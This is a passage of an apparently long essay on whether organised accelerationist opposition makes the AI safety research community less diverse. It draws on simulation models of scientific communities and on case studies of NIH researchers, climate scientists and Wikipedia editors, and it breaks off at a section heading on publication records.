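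In AI safety, the people who want to stop the race to superhuman AI mostly have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics, such as books, open letters and marches. These results suggest that they give moderates no boost. Simpson and colleagues also note that participants read the two descriptions one after the other, which favours contrast, and that leaders of a countermovement may deliberately tie moderates to radicals. Andreessen's manifesto did something similar by putting its enemies in a single list. If that works, moderates have a reason to disown their radicals. Radical behaviour can also hurt the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found, in three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, that extreme tactics reduced support because people identified less with the movement, although Simpson and colleagues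 found no such damage to broader aims.

Donors are an especially powerful outside audience. In a 1986 paper, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to the Black civil rights movement. Foundations mostly gave after protest had grown, and mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff, a pattern the paper called channelling. A donor who funds the respectable part of a movement can change the movement without forbidding anything, because the organisations it funds grow, hire and train the next recruits. Channelling may also have occurred when Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, decided to stop funding several causes.

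### What to look for in AI safety

The experiments on deviants suggest that conflict with accelerationists should make the safety community harsher towards members whose opinions resemble the accelerationists' than towards members who take the community's own position further. For example, a member who believes that extinction is very unlikely, or that faster development would be safer, should face more hostility than one who calls for a permanent worldwide ban on superhuman AI.

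Finding that forum readers dislike optimists more than they dislike extremists would not be enough, because the students in the asylum experiment showed the same preference with no open conflict at all. What matters is whether the gap grew. Let L be the average penalty for opinions that lean towards the opponent, and E the penalty for opinions equally far from the community's norm in the other direction. The penalty could be votes lost on a forum, or a lower chance of an invitation or a job. The asymmetry prediction is then

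(L after − E after) − (L before − E before) > 0

If the penalty for leaning towards the opponent was 10 votes before the conflict and 25 after it, and the penalty for going too far was 8 before and 12 after, the gap between the penalties grew from 2 to 13. The result is 13 − 2 = 11, as predicted. If the later penalties were 25 and 23, the result would be zero. The community would have become equally less tolerant of both, and something other than the resemblance to accelerationists would have to explain the change.

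A positive result could still come from learning, if new evidence had made the optimistic opinions harder to defend. But if minority views lost just as much support on questions where accelerationists have no position, such as the best way to examine a model's inner workings, conflict is an unlikely cause. If conflict is the cause, the penalty should also jump after events that intensified it, such as the fight over SB 1047, and not after a new model or an experimental result.

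Patrons and officials should do the reverse and avoid radicals, who embarrass them. Forum readers would then punish people for sounding like accelerationists, funders would avoid people who wanted a ban, and both would tolerate views in between. This prediction would be wrong if funders and forum readers turned against the same opinions at the same time.

The other mechanisms also lead to expectations that records could contradict.

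| Mechanism | What should happen in AI safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing ranks | Silence and departures rise as the conflict grows, most of all in small, close-knit groups | Loosely attached academics show the same trend, or the trend began before 2022 |
| Boundary work | Speculative research loses its place whatever its authors think about the speed of AI | Philosophical work keeps its share of conferences, reading lists and grants |
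| Creative opposition | New research agendas take up accelerationist arguments and try to answer them | Safety researchers ignore accelerationist writing, or answer it only in opinion pieces |
| Countermovement pressure | Policy work crowds onto the bills under attack, while technical work stays as spread out as before | Policy topics stay evenly spread, or technical topics narrow just as much |
| Alliance under threat | Joint work with the AI ethics community and other critics of the industry increases | Joint work stays flat or falls while the threat grows |
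| Channelling | Money moves to moderate, professional organisations after radicals or their critics become prominent | Radical groups gain share, or the money moved first |

Splits are the hardest observation to use, because a split in AI safety could fit Simmel's theory at almost any date. He expects groups to split when an attack begins, because members must choose, and again when the enemy goes away, because nothing holds them together any longer. The reasons people gave for leaving are better evidence, especially if they wrote them down at the time. A departure supports the theory if the person left because colleagues thought they were helping the accelerationists, but not if they left over a salary or a failed research project.

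## Simulation models of divided research communities

When a dissenter leaves or falls silent, research suffers only if that person's work was valuable. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to find out when dissenters' work is valuable. In some, a community does better because a few members are stubborn or badly informed. In others, members who disagree split into camps that stop learning from each other.

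### Dividing effort among approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures, and as the news spreads every chemist changes sides. Each has followed the evidence, but anyone directing the whole profession would have wanted some chemists to stay with a theory that was almost as good.

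Kitcher then works out how many. Suppose a community wants the structure of a molecule and has two methods for finding it. If n people use a method, their chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few add a lot and later ones add less. In an example with 100 researchers, p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse one, and k is 0.05 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

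| Using the better method | Using the worse method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 90 | 10 | 71.1% |
| 57 | 43 | 83.0% |

If everyone picks the likeliest method, the community's chance of success is 23 percentage points lower than with the best split. Moving only ten people to the other method recovers half of that loss, so even a small minority can help a lot. In Kitcher's formula, dividing the community improves its chances when ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN, where N is the number of researchers. With these values, a community of fewer than 14 people does best with everyone on the likelier method.

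The ten who move lower their own chance of being right, so they need a reason to move. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) points to the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A newcomer to a crowded approach has little chance of being first, so some ambitious researchers choose a different one. This incentive works only if colleagues give credit for success regardless of which approach produced it. If safety researchers would ignore a good result because it came from an approach they associate with accelerationists, researchers seeking credit would have no reason to work on that approach.

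These conclusions are disputed. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weaker assumptions make the models of Kitcher and Strevens behave quite differently. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that this model fails to show any need to divide the work. A division of effort may also not last, because a community can become locked into one theory, much as Klinger and colleagues describe for technologies. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) cites a model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf in which this happens, possibly with the worse theory.

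### How good communication can spread a mistake

Kitcher's division of labour requires some people to work on what they think is the weaker option. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that researchers who always work on the option they think is better can also stay divided for long enough, if results spread slowly. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The version that later researchers mostly use works as follows.

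1. Every simulated researcher chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works either slightly more often or slightly less often. It is in fact better, but nobody knows this.
2. Each researcher starts with a random credence, or degree of belief, that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B and the rest use A.
3. Each tries the chosen treatment a fixed number of times and counts the successes. Using A teaches nobody anything about B.
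4. Researchers look at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, then update by Bayes' rule. They multiply their old odds that B is better by a ratio, the probability of the result if B is better divided by its probability if B is worse.
5. They repeat this until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

In Zollman's example of how a community can permanently abandon the better treatment, four researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that treatment B is better. The two with credences above 0.5 test B, and both get slightly discouraging results, each with a probability of 0.4 if B is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The most confident researcher started with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Multiplying by 0.4/0.6 twice brings the odds to 0.86, which is a credence of 0.46. The other three fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Nobody now uses B, so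 no new evidence about it can arrive to change their minds.

The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, even though B is better. If the most confident researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her credence would have been 0.56. She would have tested B again and might have found the mistake.

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of three network shapes. In a cycle, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle plus one person connected to everybody, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often. The complete network did so least often but was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links were generally more reliable.

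Unlucky results influence more people in a dense network. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

In lectures for the research centre ICTS (2025), however, James Weatherall explains that researchers who share results usually do better than those who work alone, because people with different beliefs try different things and produce more varied data. Communities benefit from transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for them to find the best one and then gives way to agreement. A later paper by Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, gives two ways to get it. A community can limit the information people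 receive, or its members can start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to shift. Doing both is worse than doing either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

*Communication and Diversity* (2014), a University of Washington lecture, discusses Zollman's real-life example, research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had considered both acid and bacteria as causes. Work on bacteria largely stopped after Eddy Palmer reported in 1954 that he could not find any, and decades later bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers. The story fits the model well, but one case can't show that fast communication caused the delay.

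### What happens when researchers distrust each other

Everyone in Zollman's model believes the results they hear. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) drops that assumption. Its example is the long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one side regards its opponents as quacks, and those opponents suspect it of serving industry.

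In this model everyone sees everyone else's results but gives less weight to those from people whose credences differ from their own. Let d be the gap between two people's credences and m the strength of mistrust. As long as md is no more than 1, O'Connor and Weatherall's formula simplifies to a weighted average:

new credence = (1 − md) × credence with full trust + md × old credence

With m = 2, a gap of 0.5 is enough for one person to ignore another completely. In one version of the model, people further apart than that also ignore each other. In the other, they move away from whatever the distrusted evidence supports.

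To see how the gap can grow, suppose B works 60 percent of the time and the researchers are trying to tell whether the figure is 60 or 40. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that B is better tests it and gets seven successes in ten. That result is about five times as likely if the figure is 60 as if it is 40, so her credence rises to 0.88. The table shows how three sceptics respond to the result when m = 2. The middle row is O'Connor and Weatherall's example, and the others apply the same rule.

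| Sceptic's old credence | Weight given to the result | Credence with full trust | Actual new credence | Weight the tester's next result will get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0 |

All three have moved towards the truth. The mildest sceptic will now use B and gather evidence about it. The tester has moved further than the strongest sceptic, which widens the gap between them to 0.61. That sceptic will now ignore everything the tester finds, however good the data. Full trust would have brought all three above 0.5 at once.

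Without mistrust, the simulated communities always reach agreement. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version where people merely ignore colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own. Across all its settings, 40 percent of runs ended in agreement on the better option, 10 percent in agreement on the worse one, and 50 percent in lasting division. They warn against taking these proportions too seriously, since they depend on the settings. The direction of the effect was more consistent, with more mistrust producing more division and leaving more people with the wrong answer. At m = 1 permanent division is impossible, but agreement still took two or three times as long as without mistrust.

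Distrust did harm here because every simulated researcher was honest. O'Connor and Weatherall contrast this with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies created in 1954 and used to spread misleading results. They also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one participant is permanently biased and the others do better if they can learn to discount that participant's evidence. Safety researchers who discount a company's claims about its own product may therefore be protecting themselves. Their distrust becomes harmful when they discount honest results merely because the person reporting them holds an accelerationist opinion.

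### Why unrelated opinions cluster

People who disagree about slowing AI down often disagree about many other issues, such as whether companies should release open models. Bristow and colleagues worried that stereotypes cause disagreements to cluster like this. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) shows that the clustering can happen without stereotypes, shared values or any wish to conform.

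Their researchers face two unrelated questions and decide how much to trust each other based on their views on both. The gap d is now the straight-line distance between two people on a square, with credence on one question along each side. Suppose m = 1 and two people are in opposite camps on slowing AI down, with credences of 1 and 0. They almost agree on whether a certain way of examining a model's internals works, with credences of 0.5 and 0.6. If only the second question counted, each would give the other's evidence a weight of 0.9. When both count, the distance is √(1² + 0.1²), just over 1, and the weight is zero. A member of the same camp whose credence on the method is 0.9 is 0.4 away from the person at 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.6. The person at 0.5 therefore listens to a campmate who disagrees about the method and ignores an opponent who nearly agrees about it.

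In one set of simulations, the community was already split in half over one question when a second came up. Opinions on the second question often divided too, and when they did, the division matched the first split more closely than chance would predict. Which camp held which answer varied from run to run, so the first belief did not favour a particular answer to the second question. Weatherall and O'Connor note that because the first belief never changed, it could equally represent a social identity such as a political party. Clusters also formed when people started with random opinions on both questions, and when there were three questions instead of two.

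Most safety researchers could come to hold the same bundle of opinions through ordinary decisions about whom to believe, so finding such agreement would not show that anyone had pressured them. If conflict matters in this model, it does so by raising m, the strength of mistrust. When mistrust was very strong, the simulated community broke into four factions, one for each combination of answers, and the correlation between the two questions fell. With that much distrust, the sides in the safety community might also split rather than become more uniform.

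Weatherall and O'Connor present this as an account of how factions could form, and they don't rule out shared ideology as a cause in real cases. They also point out that a different rule for trust could reverse the effect. If people judged each other by the question on which they agreed most, every extra topic would give them another chance to find common ground. A safety researcher and an accelerationist who both admired the same experiment could keep learning from each other.

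### Variety between camps and variety inside them

Separation can preserve ideas while destroying variety. Suppose a well-connected community has an 80 percent chance of settling on the better of two approaches. It then splits into two camps that never listen to each other, each with the same 80 percent chance, independent of the other. This is a simplification, because group size affects reliability in Zollman's simulations. Both camps will be right 64 percent of the time, only one 32 percent, and neither 4 percent.

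After the split, the better approach survives in at least one camp in 96 percent of cases, up from 80. But the average researcher is no more likely to use it, and everyone within a camp uses the same approach. The split benefits the world only if the camp that got it wrong eventually looks at the other's findings. O'Connor and Weatherall make a similar point in a footnote, acknowledging that polarisation might help by giving a community more time to test every plausible theory. That benefit disappears if people never update on evidence they distrust.

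Conflict could harm the AI safety community's own research in two ways. If Simmel was right that having an enemy brings a group's members closer together, findings will spread faster within the community, and in Zollman's model this faster spread makes a group settle on an answer too early. Distrust also makes the community ignore outside results that might have corrected a wrong answer.

Diversity can also shrink when nobody distrusts anyone. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 researchers working on problems that required many connected choices. Some communities could consult an AI tool that gave everyone the same advice, copied from whoever was doing best at the time. Access to the tool reduced transient diversity by 25 percent on average. Researchers who had it improved quickly at first but settled on a solution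 before finding better ones, and asking for advice left them less time to explore.

The loss did no harm when the problem split neatly into independent parts and people used the tool in moderation, because they were converging on something good. It did the most harm in communities whose members could have explored widely by themselves. Funders or mentors who recommend whatever has worked best so far might have a similar effect, although Fazelpour and colleagues did not model them.

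### Do the models apply to AI safety?

Zollman thought his result held whatever the difference between the two treatments. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model over a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of fewer links usually disappears. Zollman had given treatment B a success rate of 0.501 and treatment A a rate of 0.5. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, raising B's rate to 0.51 cut the advantage of the cycle over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 0.525 eliminated the advantage.

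Large communities also gain little from sparser communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, researchers in the complete network found the better option 99.12 percent of the time, and those in the cycle found it 100 percent of the time. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977.

The effect never reversed in these simulations, but it mattered only when the community was small, data were scarce and the two options were hard to tell apart. Those conditions seem similar to the ones in AI safety, where few people work on any one agenda and experiments often give ambiguous results, but the resemblance is too loose to settle the matter. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities match which settings, and in a related model whose researchers often try the option they don't favour, more communication helps. They also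 think a community would do better to keep some stubborn or exploratory members, or to demand more evidence before it drops a theory, than to hide data from people who already have too little.

The criticism does not undermine the case for transient diversity, which Rosenstock and colleagues found necessary for good results in all the models they discuss. How to achieve it without too many drawbacks remains an open question, because the mechanisms that keep approaches alive can also delay agreement on a successful one, according to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* These findings are a reason to worry if safety researchers are abandoning approaches early, but not to welcome factional conflict as a way of keeping researchers apart.

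More fundamentally, these models need repeated trials with clear outcomes. Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they have it. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model can count successes and know the possible success rates in advance. Some safety questions come close to this. For example, a team can hide faults in a hundred AI models and count how many each inspection method finds. But nobody can run a hundred trials of whether superhuman AI escapes control, and safety researchers disagree about how much tests on present systems reveal about future ones. Two camps may therefore disagree about what a result means even if they trust each other's data completely.

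Zollman replies to part of this by reporting that a model with looser assumptions about the options gives similar conclusions, and by arguing that scientists often do choose between a familiar method and an uncertain new one. That defence works for choosing between research methods, such as two ways of inspecting a model, but it is much weaker for deciding whether to stop development, because the community may get only one trial.

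The simulated researchers also have no salaries or reputations to protect, report every result honestly, and cannot leave. The models can therefore show how research agendas become alike, but they cannot represent a chilling effect or the departure of people with unorthodox views.

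## How scientists in other fields responded to organised opposition

US health researchers and climate scientists both seem to have changed their work in response to organised opposition, though the evidence is much better for the health researchers. But fields also narrow when nobody is attacking them, and political opponents who have to write something together sometimes produce better work than people who agree.

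### Health researchers on a political list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of the five funded studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, Republicans in Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and the next day a committee staffer mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of them studied sex, drug use or other behaviour related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

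*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) comes closest to directly testing whether political attacks narrow research. Kempner asked these researchers what they did next. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, with a response rate of 64 percent. She then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants Toomey, the hearing or the list had singled out, and 82 (51 percent) replied.

| What researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
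|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Changed careers because of the controversy | 5% (four people) |
| Became more committed to the research | about 10% |

Researchers removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." NIH staff often recommended such changes, and most researchers considered them cosmetic. Others gave up research on abortion, condom use or the sexual health of adolescents. One stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples. Of the four who changed careers, two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research. Even the researchers who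 felt more committed censored themselves.

Just over half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they calmed their fears by censoring themselves, and then believed they were safe.

Kempner does not claim to have shown cause and effect, because she had no comparison group and people were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. Some of the most affected people may have stayed out of the study because they were afraid, since three declined because they thought somebody might subpoena the data. Others may have taken part because they were angry. But the main finding holds even if none of the 80 people who ignored the survey had dropped anything, since about 9 percent of the whole group would still have abandoned a study after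 an attack in which nobody lost a grant. Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it, and few records of grants or papers could show that reason.

Kempner's findings apply best to AI safety researchers whose opponents have power over their pay. Some work for governments that now favour faster development, and others for companies such as OpenAI, whose president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. They could face more pressure than Kempner's respondents did, because the NIH publicly defended its grant holders. Most of her respondents also felt that only federal grants could pay for projects of the size they wanted, and all but eight had already applied to the NIH again. Safety researchers who need to study the internals of the most capable models similarly depend on a few companies. Those funded by foundations that share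 their worries have less to fear from accelerationists, unless the foundations themselves become nervous.

For her study, Kempner could not use the NIH's public database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because researchers had removed the words she would have searched for. Similarly, if AI safety researchers start calling their work "security" or "reliability", a keyword count will show a decline in safety research even if they are doing as much of it as before.

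### Climate scientists and the warming "pause"

Climate scientists have faced organised opposition for decades. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Seepage* (2015) that this opposition has led climate scientists to take positions they would otherwise have been less likely to take, even while rebutting their opponents. Lewandowsky, a psychologist, gives two criteria for seepage in his own summary for Shaping Tomorrow's World, also titled *Seepage*. Scientists must have adopted assumptions or language from outside science, or from a few dissenters within it, and these must depart from the field's earlier conventions without a good scientific reason.

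He names three psychological causes. Scientists whom opponents call alarmist may play down risks to escape the label, a reaction to stereotype threat. A loud minority can make the majority believe they are outnumbered, which is the pluralistic ignorance that Bristow and colleagues describe in AI. And people tend to think persuasion works on others more than on themselves, so they don't guard against it.

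The main example is the supposed pause in global warming. Average surface temperatures rose more slowly in the 15 years or so after 1998, an unusually hot year. Opponents of climate policy called this a pause, and some climate scientists also began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky and his co-authors looked at more than 40 studies of the slowdown, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, and journals in the Nature group devoted two special editions to it.

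Lewandowsky and colleagues object that scientists responded unevenly to departures from the long-term warming trend. In the 15 years up to 2007, warming exceeded the trend by more than it fell short during the later slowdown, yet there was no similar wave of papers trying to explain it. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf supports the argument, but recalls that he and his colleagues did comment on the rapid warming in *Science* in 2007 and attributed it mainly to natural variation.

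Other scientists recognised the pressure. In *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University says he can't help thinking personal attacks make him water down his public statements. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), says denial campaigns waste scientists' time by making them defend old work.

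Richard Betts, who led research on climate impacts at the UK's Met Office, disagreed. He pointed out that scientists had studied short-term variation heavily in the 1990s, long before anyone talked of a pause. Governments had also begun to ask for forecasts of the next decade to plan for a warmer climate, which Lewandowsky accepts. Betts wrote in a comment under a hostile blog post, *Seeps and SCAMS Part III* (Sou, 2015), that he could see no evidence that scientists were behaving differently, "just supposition". Nobody had traced the words "pause" and "hiatus" back through journals and blogs to find out who used them first.

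Lewandowsky replied that the complaint was about how papers framed the topic, not whether it deserved study. He quoted papers that opened by presenting steady temperatures as a puzzle because greenhouse gases were still increasing. His co-author James Risbey added that climate scientists used to find it laughable to expect temperature and carbon dioxide to rise in lockstep. Both sides agreed that research on the slowdown was legitimate and had taught scientists something about how temperatures vary from decade to decade.

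Betts is more convincing about research priorities. Researchers would have studied the slowdown even without seepage, because the public was asking about it and governments needed to understand it. The evidence that seepage affected wording is stronger, since the quoted papers do describe an ordinary fluctuation as a challenge to the theory, but nobody has shown where the researchers got that idea.

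If opposition did influence this research, it gave climate scientists another topic. That might count as a gain in variety, although some of them would otherwise have spent the time on questions they thought more important. Seepage also moves a field towards its opponents, whereas the experiments on deviant group members suggest that a group's norm will move away from the deviant members. It would be seepage, for example, if AI safety researchers understated the risk of extinction to avoid being called doomers.

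### Caution and intolerance among climate scientists

Scientists may also be cautious by habit. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed past forecasts and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of warming, though they are often accused of alarmism. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and looked for it in predictions about Arctic ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. One cause they suggest, which does not depend on organised opposition, is that scientists value restraint and dispassion and so feel more comfortable with undramatic results.

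Some climate scientists doubt that their field underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard responded to a stronger version of the claim, saying that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Both views could be right if scientists got the overall warming roughly right but understated some of its consequences. AI safety has no comparable record of forecasts about superhuman systems, so a habit of caution would be harder to detect there.

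Critics of mainstream climate science complain of something closer to Simmel's closing of ranks. Their usual example is Lennart Bengtsson, a Swedish meteorologist and former director of Europe's main weather forecasting centre. In April 2014 he joined the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy. *The scourge of prosocial censorship* (2025), an essay on the climatologist Judith Curry's website, says his colleagues were shocked. He resigned from the foundation within weeks and blamed pressure from other scientists. Conservative newspapers also accused journals of suppressing research, but Skeptical Science's *Behind The Times* says even Bengtsson rejected that charge. Both accounts come from committed participants in the climate dispute, but they agree that the trouble began with his choice of allies. This fits the experiments in which people judged a colleague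 more harshly for leaning towards the other side.

Environmentalists used to argue that uncertainty about climate change was itself a reason to act. Asterisk's essay *Merchants of Certainty* argues that people began to treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial after Oreskes and her fellow historian Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* how industry had used uncertainty to delay regulation. The essay is about public argument and does not measure what scientists stopped saying. If it is right, though, the same opposition led some climate scientists to borrow their opponents' language and made others suspicious of anyone who sounded like an opponent.

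Seepage is harder to identify in AI safety than in climate science. Lewandowsky could call the "pause" a departure from established practice because climatologists had long agreed on how to judge a trend. AI safety researchers have few such conventions, and one who adopts an accelerationist assumption may be correcting a mistake. Climate scientists also mostly worked for universities and public agencies, whereas many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they study.

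### Fields that narrow around a leader

A field can keep out new ideas even without outside opposition. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, measured how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected other people's research. The scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

The economists defined each scientist's subfields without relying on who worked with whom. They took every paper on which the scientist was last author, the position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory, in the five years before death. For each one, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on similar subjects, and the resulting cluster counted as a subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields, which contained about 76 papers each on average by the time of the death. For comparison, the economists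 built 31,142 others around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, matching on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age.

They then compared the change after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1

The comparison matters because output in most of these subfields was already declining. If newcomers' papers fell from 100 a year to 90 where the star is alive, but only to 97.7 where the star has died, the effect would be 0.977/0.9 − 1, or about 8.6 percent, even though the number of papers fell in both groups.

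After a star scientist died, output in the subfield rose among scientists who had never written a paper with the star, while output by the star's former collaborators fell by an estimated 20.7 percent. The growth came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent ideas and were less likely to cite the dead scientist.

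Hardly any of the stars had the formal power to keep people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that judged grants, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. To see what else might discourage outsiders, the researchers split the subfields into halves. The table gives the change in papers by people who had never worked with the star. All rows except the first cover only the more heavily cited stars.

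| Feature | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the star's work | +3.7% | +13.3% |
| Similarity of papers in the subfield | +22.4% | +6.9% |
| How often two co-authors of the same person also wrote together | +13.8% | +6.6% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH funding panels | +14.3% | −7.5% |

Newcomers seem to have stayed away from close-knit subfields even after the star had gone. But the differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, and the economists warn that none of these comparisons establishes a cause.

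AI safety has several of the features that went with low entry, including prominent founders, close friendships and few funders, so its researchers could have been avoiding certain ideas out of deference to each other long before e/acc existed. If deference to leaders is the problem, rather than conflict, new approaches should appear when a leader leaves or loses standing, regardless of what accelerationists are doing.

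Medical research is a limited comparison for AI safety because it is a mature field with a huge supply of potential newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping might help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions. They also found that the newcomers didn't publish more overall but moved their effort from other subjects, so a subfield can gain fresh ideas without any increase in the total amount of scientific work.

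Surveys also find intolerance among academics whose disciplines have faced no organised attack. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys from the United States, Britain and Canada in which between 9 and 25 percent of academics, and 43 percent of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten controversial conclusions in the survey, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.35. Politics clearly matters here, but the people these professors fear include their own colleagues. If a 2026 survey finds that AI safety researchers self-censor, its results would therefore need to be compared with an earlier survey or a similar field before anyone could blame accelerationists.

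### When opponents have to write together

Political opponents can also improve each other's work. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, examined more than 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative, based on how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured the polarisation of each article's team of editors by how much the editors' scores varied. An algorithm graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale.

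Articles edited by more polarised teams received higher grades, even after Shi and colleagues controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for those on social issues or science.

The practical effect is smaller than the figure of 19 suggests. That figure is for a one-unit increase in variance, the largest the scale allows, which would require half the team to sit at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size would raise the odds by roughly 12 percent for a political article and by 2 or 3 percent for a scientific one. The political scores were also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party loyalties of the 28 American editors the researchers could check.

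On the articles' discussion pages, the most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6 percent narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, but used a 23.4 percent more varied vocabulary. The polarised teams also argued more, with less abuse, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. So disagreement concentrated attention on a few contested points and produced more ways of looking at them. Counting only topics would have suggested that conflict made the discussion less diverse.

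Shi and colleagues could not assign editors to teams at random, so part of the result may be explained by the kind of person who is willing to work with opponents. The collaboration also depended on unusual conditions. Wikipedia has one article on each subject, so people who want to influence it have to deal with its other editors. The rules apply to everyone, and moderators can reverse changes, lock pages or ban people. James Evans, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that without such rules an online community may become toxic, with shorter conversations and worse results.

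The two sides also have to be fairly equal. Editors who worked alone to correct articles controlled by a like-minded group described bitter fights that often ended in bans.

Safety researchers and accelerationists seldom argue under these conditions, since on social media and in election campaigns they have no common text to improve and no referee whom both accept. Peer review comes closer, because a sceptical reviewer and a safety researcher must discuss the same paper under an editor's rules. A lone safety researcher inside a company or government department that has already decided to move fast is in much the same position as the editors who were eventually banned.

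## Publication records: who works with whom and on what

Papers and forum posts show what people worked on and with whom, whatever reasons they give. The number of AI safety papers published each year has grown about tenfold since 2021, and their main subject has changed. Much of that change began before accelerationists organised, and Simpson's index shows no clear fall in diversity. The records are much weaker evidence about the community's close-knit core, which the conflict should affect most.

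### The field in March 2022

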